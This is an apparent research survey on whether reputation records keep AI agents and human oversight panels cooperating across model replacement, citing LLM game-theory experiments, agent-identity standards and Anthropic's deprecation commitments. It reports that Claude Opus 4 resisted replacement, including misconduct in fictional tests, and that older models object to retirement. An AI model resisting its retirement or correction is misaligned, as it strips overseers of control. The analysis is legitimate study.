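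Another approach ties an agent's identity to a particular model. BlockEden.xyz's *ERC-8220 and the Immutable Seal* (2026) describes a proposal to attach to that identity a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and a second fingerprint of the list of its training data. These would show which model the owner had promised to use, but a client who receives an answer remotely cannot tell from them which model produced it. Most operators also rent their models and never see the weights, so only the developer could supply the fingerprint of the weights. If the fingerprints are sealed permanently, an honest upgrade needs a new seal, which must refer back to the old identity to keep the operator answerable for its record.

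Even careful researchers can find it hard to tell which model they are using. When Zhao and Zhao moved agents between OpenAI's Codex and an assistant called Muse, they could not independently confirm which model Codex had served, and they did not know which model Muse used.

Clients can also test for changes themselves. Statistical monitoring like that in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a change but can't show whether the agent has become less honest. Repeating a fixed set of games would test conduct directly, if the tester chose the right measure. At the rates Affonso found, about 50 games with each version would usually be enough to tell Sonnet 4.5 from Sonnet 4.6 by their play in the final rounds, while using their average cooperation would take thousands of decisions.

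Outside auditors could do this testing for clients. Antoine describes another standard, ERC-8041, under which an auditing firm keeps its own list of approved agents, which the agents' owners cannot edit. But an approval given before a swap still describes the old configuration, so he recommends checking again when each job begins.

These measures mainly help keep predictions of the next version's conduct reliable. The incentive to cooperate still depends on linking each new version to its operator's past conduct, which the Agent Name Service would allow.

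### Identities that outlast a model

Zhao and Zhao give rules for moving an agent's identity, memory and unfinished work to a new model. The operator first stops the old copy and withdraws its authority to act. The operator then saves the agent's state, checks it, connects it to the new model and loads it there. The new copy may resume work only after further checks.

Researchers moved five agents from Codex to Muse and back, with a person relaying messages to Muse. All five kept their identities and memories and finished the task they had started. In another trial, the researchers shut down the process in the middle of a task. The agent later completed the task once, and the system rejected a reply labelled for the abandoned request. The tasks were simple arithmetic, but the results suggest that a successor can reliably take over its predecessor's commitments. The rules cannot stop someone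 who copies the agent along with working passwords and ignores the withdrawal of authority.

Taking over a commitment is different from acting as the predecessor would have acted. The benchmark that Zhao and Zhao built, PAI-Bench, comes closer to testing this. Each agent receives an identity contract, a file that sets out its name, origins, mission, values and habits, together with rules on who may change them. The researchers gave 16 invented identities to three models in the GPT-5.6 family and put 32 tests to each. Another AI model graded the answers, with these average scores:

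| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the identity | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| Acting on its values and habits | 61% | 56% | 82% |
| Resisting false claims about it | 55% | 58% | 68% |

The models recalled the same identities about equally well, but Sol acted on them far more consistently than Terra. An operator who moved an agent from Sol to Terra might therefore find that it could still recall its values but followed them less often. Zhao and Zhao did not test such a move, since they started every agent afresh. They also took only one answer per test from each agent. The grades are uncertain too, because when Claude regraded half the answers, its average was 12.5 points lower and the two graders gave the same mark only 48 per cent of the time.

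Partners who want to know about an agent's past should ask precise questions. In a follow-up with eight identities, no agent named its predecessor when asked broadly where it came from, but seven did when asked for their "direct identity parent".

A related draft standard, *ERC-8350*, would let others verify successive versions of an agent's memory without its contents being made public. That could help a partner detect whether an operator had altered the notes a new model inherited, but it would not show whether the original notes were true.

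### Developers' promises to earlier models

Models may also need a record of how developers behave. A developer may promise a model something in return for accepting retirement or being candid about its own faults. The developer will still be operating when the promise falls due, but the model will be out of service, so only later models could respond if the developer broke it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record their preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. One reason was safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 used ethical means to argue against its replacement where it could, but resorted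 to misconduct when it had no other option.

Anthropic had already tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses were broadly neutral about its retirement. They included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial page of advice for users.

Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. In its interview, the model said it was "at peace" with retirement and asked for somewhere to share its reflections. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could still use the model, others could request access, and the model would publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models,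 and The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* called Opus 3 a special case.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. Continued access to Opus 3 shows that Anthropic kept one set of weights. Anthropic has retired seven more models since, and its list of retirements does not show which of them it interviewed. Its promise to give customers at least 60 days' notice is the easiest to check, and Anthropic has kept it in all eleven announcements on the list. Opus 3 had 189 days' notice, while every model whose retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 had between 60 and 62.

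Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, argues that older Claude models strongly object to retirement and that newer ones object less. She suspects the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Training may instead have worked as intended, since Anthropic says it wants models to relate to retirement more positively. Interviews alone cannot settle which explanation is right because, as Anthropic warns, a model's answers may depend on how much it trusts the company and believes the interview is genuine.

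Later models could hold a developer to its word only if they learned what it did. They could find out from training data, a search or documents that somebody gives them. The developer selects the training data, so it has considerable control over the record of its own conduct. Anthropic has promised to preserve its interviews but has not promised to publish them. The record would be harder to edit if outsiders held copies.

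The models would also have to believe the account of how the developer treated earlier models. A model that often sees invented stories about its replacement in tests may assume that a true one is another test. If it did believe the account, it would still need a reason to expect similar treatment, and a favour to one especially popular model gives it little reason. It would also have to care about that treatment and be free to act differently because of it. If training makes a model equally candid whether or not the developer keeps its promises, the record won't affect its candour.

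The developer has a self-interested reason to keep a promise only if it expects enough later models to respond. Suppose it loses 3 units of value by keeping the promise, and gains 1 unit from each of the next ten models that becomes more candid because it learns the promise was kept. The developer then comes out ahead if more than three of them respond. A developer might still keep its word for moral reasons, and Anthropic cites uncertainty about whether models have interests that matter.

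Neither of Anthropic's announcements includes results from a test of whether models behave differently when told about these commitments. A developer could test this by giving some copies of a model an accurate account of what happened to its predecessors, giving other copies no account, and comparing how the two groups respond to the prospect of replacement.

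## Whether language models cooperate on the strength of records

A shared record can restrain AI agents only if other agents consult it and respond. In the theories, players choose their best reply to what they read, but language models may not. In experiments, language models usually cooperate more when given information about a partner's past. The gain ranges from slight to nearly complete, and it seems to depend on the form of the record and on whether agents can refuse a partner.

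### A record compared with other arrangements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning). They told each model to maximize its own points in four games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with *g* and *l* both equal to 1, as in the two-seat game. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers set prices, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.

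The models played each game once, as a baseline, and then under several arrangements. Under repetition, they kept the same partners and saw their last three rounds together. Under reputation, they met random partners and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A longer version of this record also covered the earlier partners' own histories. In both arrangements, the models knew that each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

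The last two arrangements did not use a record. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, such as one that cooperated only if everyone had delegated the choice. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma had to pay the other player 2, a player would get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, whatever the other did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

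The table shows the average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
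| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Changing partners therefore removed slightly more than half of the benefit of repetition with the shorter record, and about 70 per cent with the longer one, even though the models could still see three rounds of each partner's past. This may be partly because the group was mixed. Two cooperative models can keep cooperating under repetition whatever the others do, but under reputation they regularly meet the least cooperative models, and each defection can make later partners less likely to cooperate.

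Some records also began with defection. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before any player had a history, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The average under repetition rose to 0.99. They could not run this simulation for reputation, so it is unclear whether competition between models would make records work better. Models changed partners from round to round, but none were replaced during play.

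### Whether the models misread the record

The longer record did worse than the shorter one, which seems odd. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under reputation, and the strictest version of their proof needs the longer record so that players can tell whether an earlier defection was a justified punishment. But that proof also needs a record that goes back to the start, and the models saw only three rounds.

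In the prisoner's dilemma, the shorter record may already have been enough to support cooperation. The paper's sample prompt, which shows the longer record, gives both players' choices and points for every past round. If the shorter record used the same entries and left out only the earlier partners' histories, it was a second-order record, which Clark and colleagues found to be enough for any *g* and *l*.

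For example, suppose that whenever only one partner cooperated, both partners lost their good standing for the next three rounds. If everyone else was in good standing, a cheat would gain 1 and lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95. The models had the information to follow such a rule, but nobody had given them the rule, and each would have had to guess that the others were following it too.

The harm from the longer record may also be less general than the average suggests. About two thirds of the drop came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of record length and probability of continuing, and the longer record did better in two of them.

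The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Only first-round partners had no history, so this difference may reflect a decline in cooperation over time rather than a failure to reward good conduct.

The wording may have made matters worse. In the sample prompt, Agent 10 defected in round 8 against Agent 9, who had cooperated. This defection appears four times because it belongs to several nested histories, so a model could easily overestimate how often Agent 10 cheated. The record also does not go back far enough to show whether Agent 9 had deserved it.

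Tewolde and colleagues accept that the harm may have come from their wording rather than the extra information. Researchers could test this by listing each act only once, or by replacing the history with a label of good or bad standing. Tewolde and colleagues leave records with built-in rules of this kind to future work.

Models may well understand such labels. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge people who had helped or refused to help others. Most model families were moving away from condemning every refusal and towards excusing people who refused to help someone with a bad reputation. However, nearly all the models' judgements varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. A platform that let a model assign the labels might therefore treat some people unfairly.

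### Old defections in a long record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that more history can reduce cooperation even between fixed partners. They had copies of the same model play one another for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds each copy could see, from none to 80. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, and stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in 21 per cent when it could see 80.

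To test whether the length of the prompts or their content had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept the prompts equally long but replaced the real history with invented rounds of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the models were mainly responding to old defections. When the prompt includes 80 rounds of history, a single defection stays there for a long time, and each retaliation adds another.

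The partners in this experiment never changed, so it does not directly test a public record. But a model that inherited a long log from its predecessor would start with all the past conflicts in its prompt. A label of good or bad standing might avoid this, because the new model would not have to read the old rounds.

### Records that agents write themselves

Models have done much better with records in the form of comments. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a donor can accept a loss to give another agent a larger benefit, and no pair meets twice. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. In the comparison group, the same agents played without the messages, so each had information only about its own past rounds. The table shows how often agents chose to give.

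| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. The results for Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Gemini varied widely between the five runs. The games were also short. Agents lost one point for each refusal, and those that never gave finished with −4, so each agent had only about four chances to give. The comparison group had no public information, so the experiment shows that these messages are better than nothing, but not that they are better than an accurate log of who gave.

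Zhu and colleagues compared the messages with a simpler record in which the recipient posted only a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents were not told which digit was good. Even when they were told, several models cooperated less than with full messages. This supports the idea that the models in *CoopEval* lacked a shared way of reading the record. Other agents can learn from a written complaint both what the donor did and that the writer considers it wrong.

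Agents write the messages, so they can lie. In another test, two attackers always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience. A newly installed model would have no experience to check them against unless it inherited its predecessor's.

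In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their partners as well. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent wrote short assessments of the agents it had met or heard about, scored them from −1 to 1 and decided which to deal with again. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme and invested through one another. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds.

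| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Assessments without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents used the assessments both to decide how to behave and to drop bad partners. Ren and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so partner choice may explain much of the success. In Clark and colleagues' theory, even a plain list of past acts is enough to sustain cooperation if players can walk away from a deal.

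Gossip added little here, probably because agents could deal with the same partners repeatedly and judge them firsthand. About 90 per cent of it was positive, so it would be a poor way to warn others about cheats. Each agent also kept its own assessments, so there was no single record for a newcomer to consult. If an operator replaced an agent without passing on its notes, the new one would have to learn from scratch whom to trust.

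### Whether stronger reasoning helps

Several earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others. But in newer experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, nearly all of the recent models defected when they played a game only once, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, was the exception and cooperated about half of the time in three of the four games.

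Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models responded more strongly to incentives than chat models did. The reasoning models never gave without messages but gave most of the time with them. They also gave more when future payoffs counted for more. When they knew how many rounds there would be, they mostly refused to give even with messages, while some chat models went on giving. The reasoning models' behavior matches what the theory predicts for self-interested players.

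If that pattern holds, better reasoning will make a record more effective in the middle of a model's term and less effective just before an announced retirement. These models were told to pursue only their own payoffs, so the prediction may not apply to models with other instructions.

Other results show that the kind of reasoning matters. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation often fell less over long histories when models answered without reasoning first. But when they trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of long-term reasoning, its cooperation with 80 rounds of history in view rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game. The player cooperated in 98 per cent of the examples that passed their filter for this style of reasoning, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate and not only to think ahead.

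*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, 2025) also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. The study repeated an earlier simulation in which agents have to avoid exhausting a shared resource.

### Ten generations of the same model

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a test of replacement. Twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds, each starting with 10 units. In each round, a donor could give away any amount, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, and the agents did not know when the game would end.

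After the game, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations.

Before each decision, the donor saw a chain of past donations up to three steps long. It might show that the recipient had given 60 per cent of its units to a second agent in the previous round, and that the second agent had given 50 per cent to a third in the round before that. The donor therefore saw only one act by the recipient, along with some evidence about whether the second agent had deserved that treatment.

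Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed little reliable change with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a certain level of initial generosity to succeed, though five runs are too few to establish this.

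When donors saw only one step of the chain, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. Extra context helped here, whereas it seemed to do harm in *CoopEval*. This may be because the chain was much easier to read than the nested histories, but the models and games also differed. The agents may have used the extra steps to judge whether a refusal was justified, or only to learn how generous the group was. Vallinder and Hughes do not report a version without records, so their results cannot show how much of the cooperation depended on them.

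In a variant, a donor could spend some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, groups of Claude agents became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The threat of punishment may explain the gain, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain it. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o's results hardly changed.

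Claude's success could also have a cause unrelated to records. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read. If they did this regardless of which strategies had succeeded, donations would rise even without any reward for generosity. Vallinder and Hughes noticed this pattern but could not rule out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison group without selection in its own experiment to address this problem.

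The experiment also differs from real replacement in two important ways. First, the agents passed on strategies but not records. Each generation began with an empty history, so new agents inherited no reputation and surviving agents lost theirs. Second, every generation in a run used the same model. A new agent was another copy with new instructions, which is more like an operator rewriting a prompt than a developer releasing a new version.

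*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied a different question with newer models. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three other games, and simulated users who copied whichever strategies earned the most. Large groups became mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. Copying successful strategies is evidently not enough to keep a large group cooperative, but the experiment did not show whether a good record would have helped.

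### A test with real replacement

None of these experiments replaces a model with a new version that inherits its record. In a direct test, several models could trade with one another under lasting account names. Partway through, the researchers would replace the models behind some of the accounts but keep the accounts' records.

Researchers could compare accounts that kept their records with accounts that started afresh, and announced replacements with hidden ones. They could also replace some players one at a time and others all at once. If players care only about what happens during their own terms, the theory predicts that cooperation survives only when they are replaced one at a time. Restarting the same model in some seats would show how much of any change came from the interruption alone.

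The choice of versions would matter because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in Affonso's games, while GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3. If partners trusted the newcomer equally in both cases, they would be relying on the name. If they gradually adjusted to the newcomer's own conduct, the researchers could measure how long the old record kept influencing them. Open-weight models would make the experiment easier to repeat, because developers cannot withdraw copies that researchers already have.

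The record should also contain a known share of errors. In the chain game with standing labels, self-interested players can sustain cooperation until about 27 per cent of labels are wrong. Researchers could give models the same payoffs and labels, make 5, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels wrong, and see whether cooperation breaks down where the theory predicts.

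## Whether rotating members and overseers keep cooperation going

Experiments with people come closer to real replacement than experiments with language models do. Players join a group or a sequence, act for a limited time, and then hand over to successors who can sometimes see what they did. In some of these experiments players cooperate a good deal, but there is little evidence that the record is the cause.

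### Generosity without a record

*Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment* (van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues, 1998) tested whether people support the previous generation because the next one can see what they did. Players took turns in a line. Each had a high income when young and a low one when old, and could not save. When young, each player chose how much to give to the old player before him. Players knew what earlier players had given in one version but not in the other. A player would earn 9 if nobody gave anything and 25 if everybody gave the best amount.

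Players earned 21 on average, or three quarters of the possible gain. But they gave as much when they knew nothing about the past as when they could look it up, and those who gave more did not receive more from their successors. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), a discussion paper on the same question, had reported weak signs that successors rewarded generosity. It also found that experienced players kept giving.

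Helland, Hovi and Monkerud (2012) point out in *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?* that the players knew which round would be the last. Self-interested players would therefore have given nothing, with or without a record. The experiment shows that people support one another for reasons other than self-interest, but it doesn't show whether a record would help when the game has no known end.

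### Advice to punish cheats

Offerman and colleagues avoided a known last round by ending the chain game with a lottery. Of their 77 subjects at Tilburg University, 38 first read a recommendation to follow grim trigger, which they were told came from an earlier participant. The other 39 received no advice. Each subject made at most one choice, after seeing all the earlier ones, and also wrote a strategy for every possible history. The 1998 working paper gives these results:

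| | No advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices (A) | 5 of 31 (16%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Strategy: always B | 28 people | 16 people |
| Strategy: always A | 5 | 2 |
| Strategy: grim trigger, as recommended | – | 8 |
| Strategy: a similar rule of their own | 2 | 12 |
| Other strategies | 4 | 0 |

The advice seems to have increased cooperation, though the difference is only marginally significant. According to the working paper, 20 of the 38 people who read the advice wrote strategies that responded to the past. But in the version published in 2001, Offerman and colleagues reported that most people ignored the history even with advice.

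The advice might have reduced cooperation in a longer line. Offerman and colleagues put the written strategies in random order a million times and calculated what each would choose. Without advice, the cooperation rate was about 18 per cent throughout the line. With advice, it began at 37 per cent but quickly fell to 7 per cent, because a single B made every later player using grim trigger choose B too. With 16 of 38 people always choosing B, the chance that five people in a row would be willing to cooperate is about 6.5 per cent.

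More forgiving advice would have helped a little at best. If the eight people who adopted grim trigger had instead copied the previous choice, cooperation would have fallen to 9 per cent. If they had punished cheats but spared anyone who punished a cheat, it would have averaged 23 per cent. But no individual had a reason to switch to this second rule, because someone who followed it would have earned 34.4 on average, compared with 36.0 for someone who always chose B.

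Some people also found it hard to punish. In five cases, someone who had adopted grim trigger on paper chose A in the actual game when the rule called for B. Offerman and colleagues suspect that these players only then realized how harsh the rule was.

### Why attention to history is not enough

In *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, Xu and Potters compared cooperation in two-member organizations that replaced one member at a time and in those that replaced both at once. When replacement was staggered, newcomers responded to the organization's history, as the theory predicts, but cooperation was not substantially higher.

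The figures from the chain game show how both findings can be true. Among the people who had received advice, 60 per cent chose A after an A, and 29 per cent did so after a B. Good conduct therefore doubled a player's chance of good treatment. But a player facing those odds would still expect only 36 from choosing A, and about 42 from choosing B. If successors choose A with probability *a* after an A and *b* after a B, cooperation pays only if

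35*a* − 40*b* > 15.

For cooperation to be the better choice, *a* would have to be above 76 per cent with *b* at 29 per cent, or *b* below 15 per cent with *a* at 60 per cent. Cheating can therefore be the better choice even when successors pay close attention to the record.

Attentive newcomers also carry on bad habits as well as good ones. If *a* and *b* stayed the same down a long line, the share of players choosing A would settle at

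*b*/(1 − *a* + *b*),

or about 42 per cent in this case. Suppose newcomers became stricter and chose A after a B only 10 per cent of the time. Cooperation would then pay, but the share choosing A would settle at 20 per cent unless players noticed the new incentive and changed their behaviour. These numbers belong to the chain game, but the difficulty is more general. Someone who joins a group and reads that its members cheat one another has good reason to cheat too, so a record is better at preserving cooperation than at starting it.

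### Members in their last term

A bad record does little harm to a member who is about to leave. Helland and colleagues studied this problem with 80 students at a Norwegian business school, in 16 groups of five. Three players were active in each round. A newcomer normally played for three rounds, moving up one position each time, and then left. In each round, an active player could keep 100 units or contribute them. A contribution paid 60 units to each of the three active players, including the contributor, who therefore lost 40.

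In half of the groups, the two remaining players could vote to give the departing player a prize of 50, at no cost to themselves. In the last two rounds, computer players that followed grim trigger filled the empty places, so even the last student to leave had successors who would respond to past play. The table shows how often the students contributed.

| | No prize possible | Prize possible |
|---|---|---|
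| Players with at least one more round to play | 46% | 70% |
| Players in their last round | 15% | 75% |
| Players in their last round, after someone had broken the agreement | 7% | 57% |

The prize made a large difference to departing players. The increase among the others might be due to chance.

In theory, the prize works because players withhold it from anyone who has cheated, and from everyone once cooperation has failed. But the remaining players voted for it 80 per cent of the time, often after cooperation had broken down. In the last two rounds, everyone knew that the computer players would veto the prize after any earlier breach. Even so, 42 per cent of departing players in groups with such a breach contributed, compared with none in the groups without prizes.

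Helland and colleagues think the prize worked mainly by drawing attention to cooperation. Departing players may also have seen their contributions as a gift and the prize as a gift in return, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Awarding the prize also required unusually little sacrifice, whereas in the two-seat game the younger player has to accept a loss to reward the older one. People may be less willing to do that.

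The last-term problem is milder in real legislatures. According to Helland and colleagues, most studies of the United States Congress find that members attend less in their final term, but few find that they vote differently. A common explanation for the unchanged voting is that voters elect people who already share their views. If the same is true of oversight panels, careful selection may do more to preserve departing members' judgement than to preserve their diligence.

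### Outside work as a sign of commitment

The players in these experiments could see who had contributed. Members of a review panel can read a colleague's report, but they cannot easily tell how carefully he examined the evidence. Lancia and Russo (2016), in *Cooperation in Organizations through Self-Commitment Actions*, studied an organization with one junior and one senior member. The organization's results depend partly on the members' hidden effort and partly on luck. Members also do outside work, such as consulting, which benefits only themselves but which everyone can see.

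Lancia and Russo (2018) explain in *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions* that the senior member always shirks because he is about to leave. The organization therefore has to motivate the junior member. It can threaten to end cooperation after a bad result, which would leave him worse off when he becomes senior. But bad luck would then sometimes end cooperation even when every junior member had worked hard.

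Suppose a junior member gets a good result 90 per cent of the time if he works and 50 per cent if he shirks. Shirking gains him 1 now, and he will lose 5 later if cooperation ends. To deter him, the organization must end cooperation after half of all bad results, since shirking raises the chance of a bad result by 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1. Even if every junior member works, cooperation will end in 5 per cent of rounds.

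Now suppose he publicly limits his consulting, so that he has less use for the time he would save by shirking. If shirking gains him only 0.6, the organization needs to end cooperation after only 30 per cent of bad results, which is 3 per cent of rounds. An honest junior member's expected loss from undeserved punishment falls from 0.25 to 0.15. He is therefore better off if the consulting he gives up was worth less than 0.1 to him. If he takes on more than the agreed amount, everyone can see it, so the organization can end cooperation without risk of punishing bad luck.

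The reverse applies to outside activities that make the main job easier, such as training, which members should do more of than they would choose for themselves. In both cases, the sacrifice matters less when colleagues can judge one another's effort more accurately. In organizations with longer careers, the youngest members should make the largest sacrifices, because they are more likely to suffer a punishment before they leave and are therefore more tempted to shirk.

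Lancia and Russo also warn that a compulsory minimum of work for the organization can backfire. It reduces what members can gain by shirking, but it also makes voluntary restraint a greater sacrifice and a weaker signal. Rules that require members to report their outside work avoid this problem, because they make restraint visible without imposing it. A panel that oversees AI developers could publish a register of its members' paid work. Newcomers could then check their colleagues' commitments without relying on anyone's account of them.

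### Terms and files for bodies that oversee AI

Staggered terms would spread out panel members' final years without reducing their number. Consider a panel of six with three-year terms. If two members leave each year, four always expect to stay. If all six leave together, every third year is the last for all of them. Suppose members did their work as often as the students in Helland and colleagues' study contributed when no prize was possible. On average, about 2.2 members of the staggered panel would do their work in any year. The other panel would average 2.8 in each of the first two years and 0.9 in the third.

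The average over three years is the same, but a developer could save its riskiest system for the year when hardly anyone is paying attention. By the last-round argument, the panel whose members leave together would also do worse in its earlier years. Xu and Potters' findings suggest that staggering alone will not make a panel cooperative, but it does prevent a year in which every member is about to leave.

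Like a retiring model's handover notes, a panel's file should show what led to each dispute, so that a newcomer does not mistake a penalty for unfair treatment. If the panel stopped giving a developer fast reviews because the developer had withheld test results, the file should state which results it withheld, which rule the panel applied and when the penalty ends. The file should also list outstanding promises, such as a developer's agreement to repeat a test by a certain date. If it also shows how each member voted and why, newcomers can judge their colleagues individually.

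It also matters who keeps this file. The developer would prefer to lose the complaints against it, and a departing member may leave out his own mistakes. A permanent secretariat has less reason to do either, but it can gain great influence over newcomers who know only what it tells them. If the panel and the developer each held an identical copy, it would be harder for either to change the file unnoticed. The panel could keep separate confidential notes, as long as the shared file includes every decision that binds the developer.

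Another way to fill seats is to let current members elect future ones. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its new Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power to choose some of the company's directors, would serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. Because the terms are so short, a trustee who cannot expect another is always close to his last round. If trustees can serve again, they have a reason to keep working, since the colleagues who vote have seen their work. But colleagues may also prefer candidates who will not challenge them, so this method can preserve a lax standard as easily as a strict one.

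Outside auditors face a different problem if the company they audit decides whether to keep them. An auditor who hopes to be reappointed has a reason to please the company, but one who cannot be reappointed has less reason to work hard in the final year. An auditing firm with many clients still has a reputation to protect, as in Kreps's model, but only if those clients value strictness and can learn how well the firm did its work. Publishing the audit reports would help, especially if later evidence showed which reports had missed something.

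### When continuity protects the wrong agreement

Long relationships between overseers and companies can be useful. A power company will hesitate to build a plant that lasts for decades if it fears the next regulator will not let it recover the cost. An AI developer may likewise be more willing to report its own failures if it expects later reviewers to honour a promise of fair treatment. Offerman and colleagues mention Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) as an application of overlapping generations to regulators and the firms they regulate. The title refers to people moving between jobs in regulation and the regulated industry.

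The same continuity can sustain an agreement that harms the public. Suppose an inspector serves for four years, and lenient inspections are worth 3 a year to a company. Leniency puts the inspector's reputation at risk, which he counts as a loss of 1 a year. The company promises him a reward worth 5 when he leaves, such as a well-paid job. It could then save 5 by breaking its promise. But if his successor heard about this, he would refuse a similar deal worth 7 (12 − 5) to the company, so the company keeps its promise.

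Like the parting gift in the two-seat game, this agreement fails if the newcomer does not know how the company treated his predecessor.

Shorter terms do not necessarily break the agreement. With one-year terms, each inspector would lose only 1 by being lenient, so a reward of 1.25 would be enough. The company would still pay it, because the next deal would be worth 1.75. But shorter terms bring in more inspectors, any of whom might refuse to take part. If one inspector in ten would report such an offer, the chance of the company meeting none of them over 12 years is 73 per cent with four-year terms and 28 per cent with one-year terms.

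A waiting period before inspectors may work for companies they have inspected reduces the reward for leniency instead. In the example, it would have to lower the value of the job from 5 to less than 4, the inspector's total loss from being lenient. Helland and colleagues' exit prizes suggest that oversight bodies should not try to abolish all rewards for departing members. A reward from colleagues can encourage a member to do his job to the end, but the same reward from the company he oversees gives him a reason not to.

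Overseers can also keep the file open while limiting newcomers' private contact with their predecessors and the company. A secret agreement depends on information that nobody would put in an official file, so a newcomer usually has to learn of it from one of them. He can still learn the panel's standards from the reasons it publishes for its decisions. If he finds that the panel treated one developer more gently than others in similar cases, he can ask why. However, a written file rarely contains everything an experienced reviewer knows, so newcomers may miss problems that their predecessors would have spotted.

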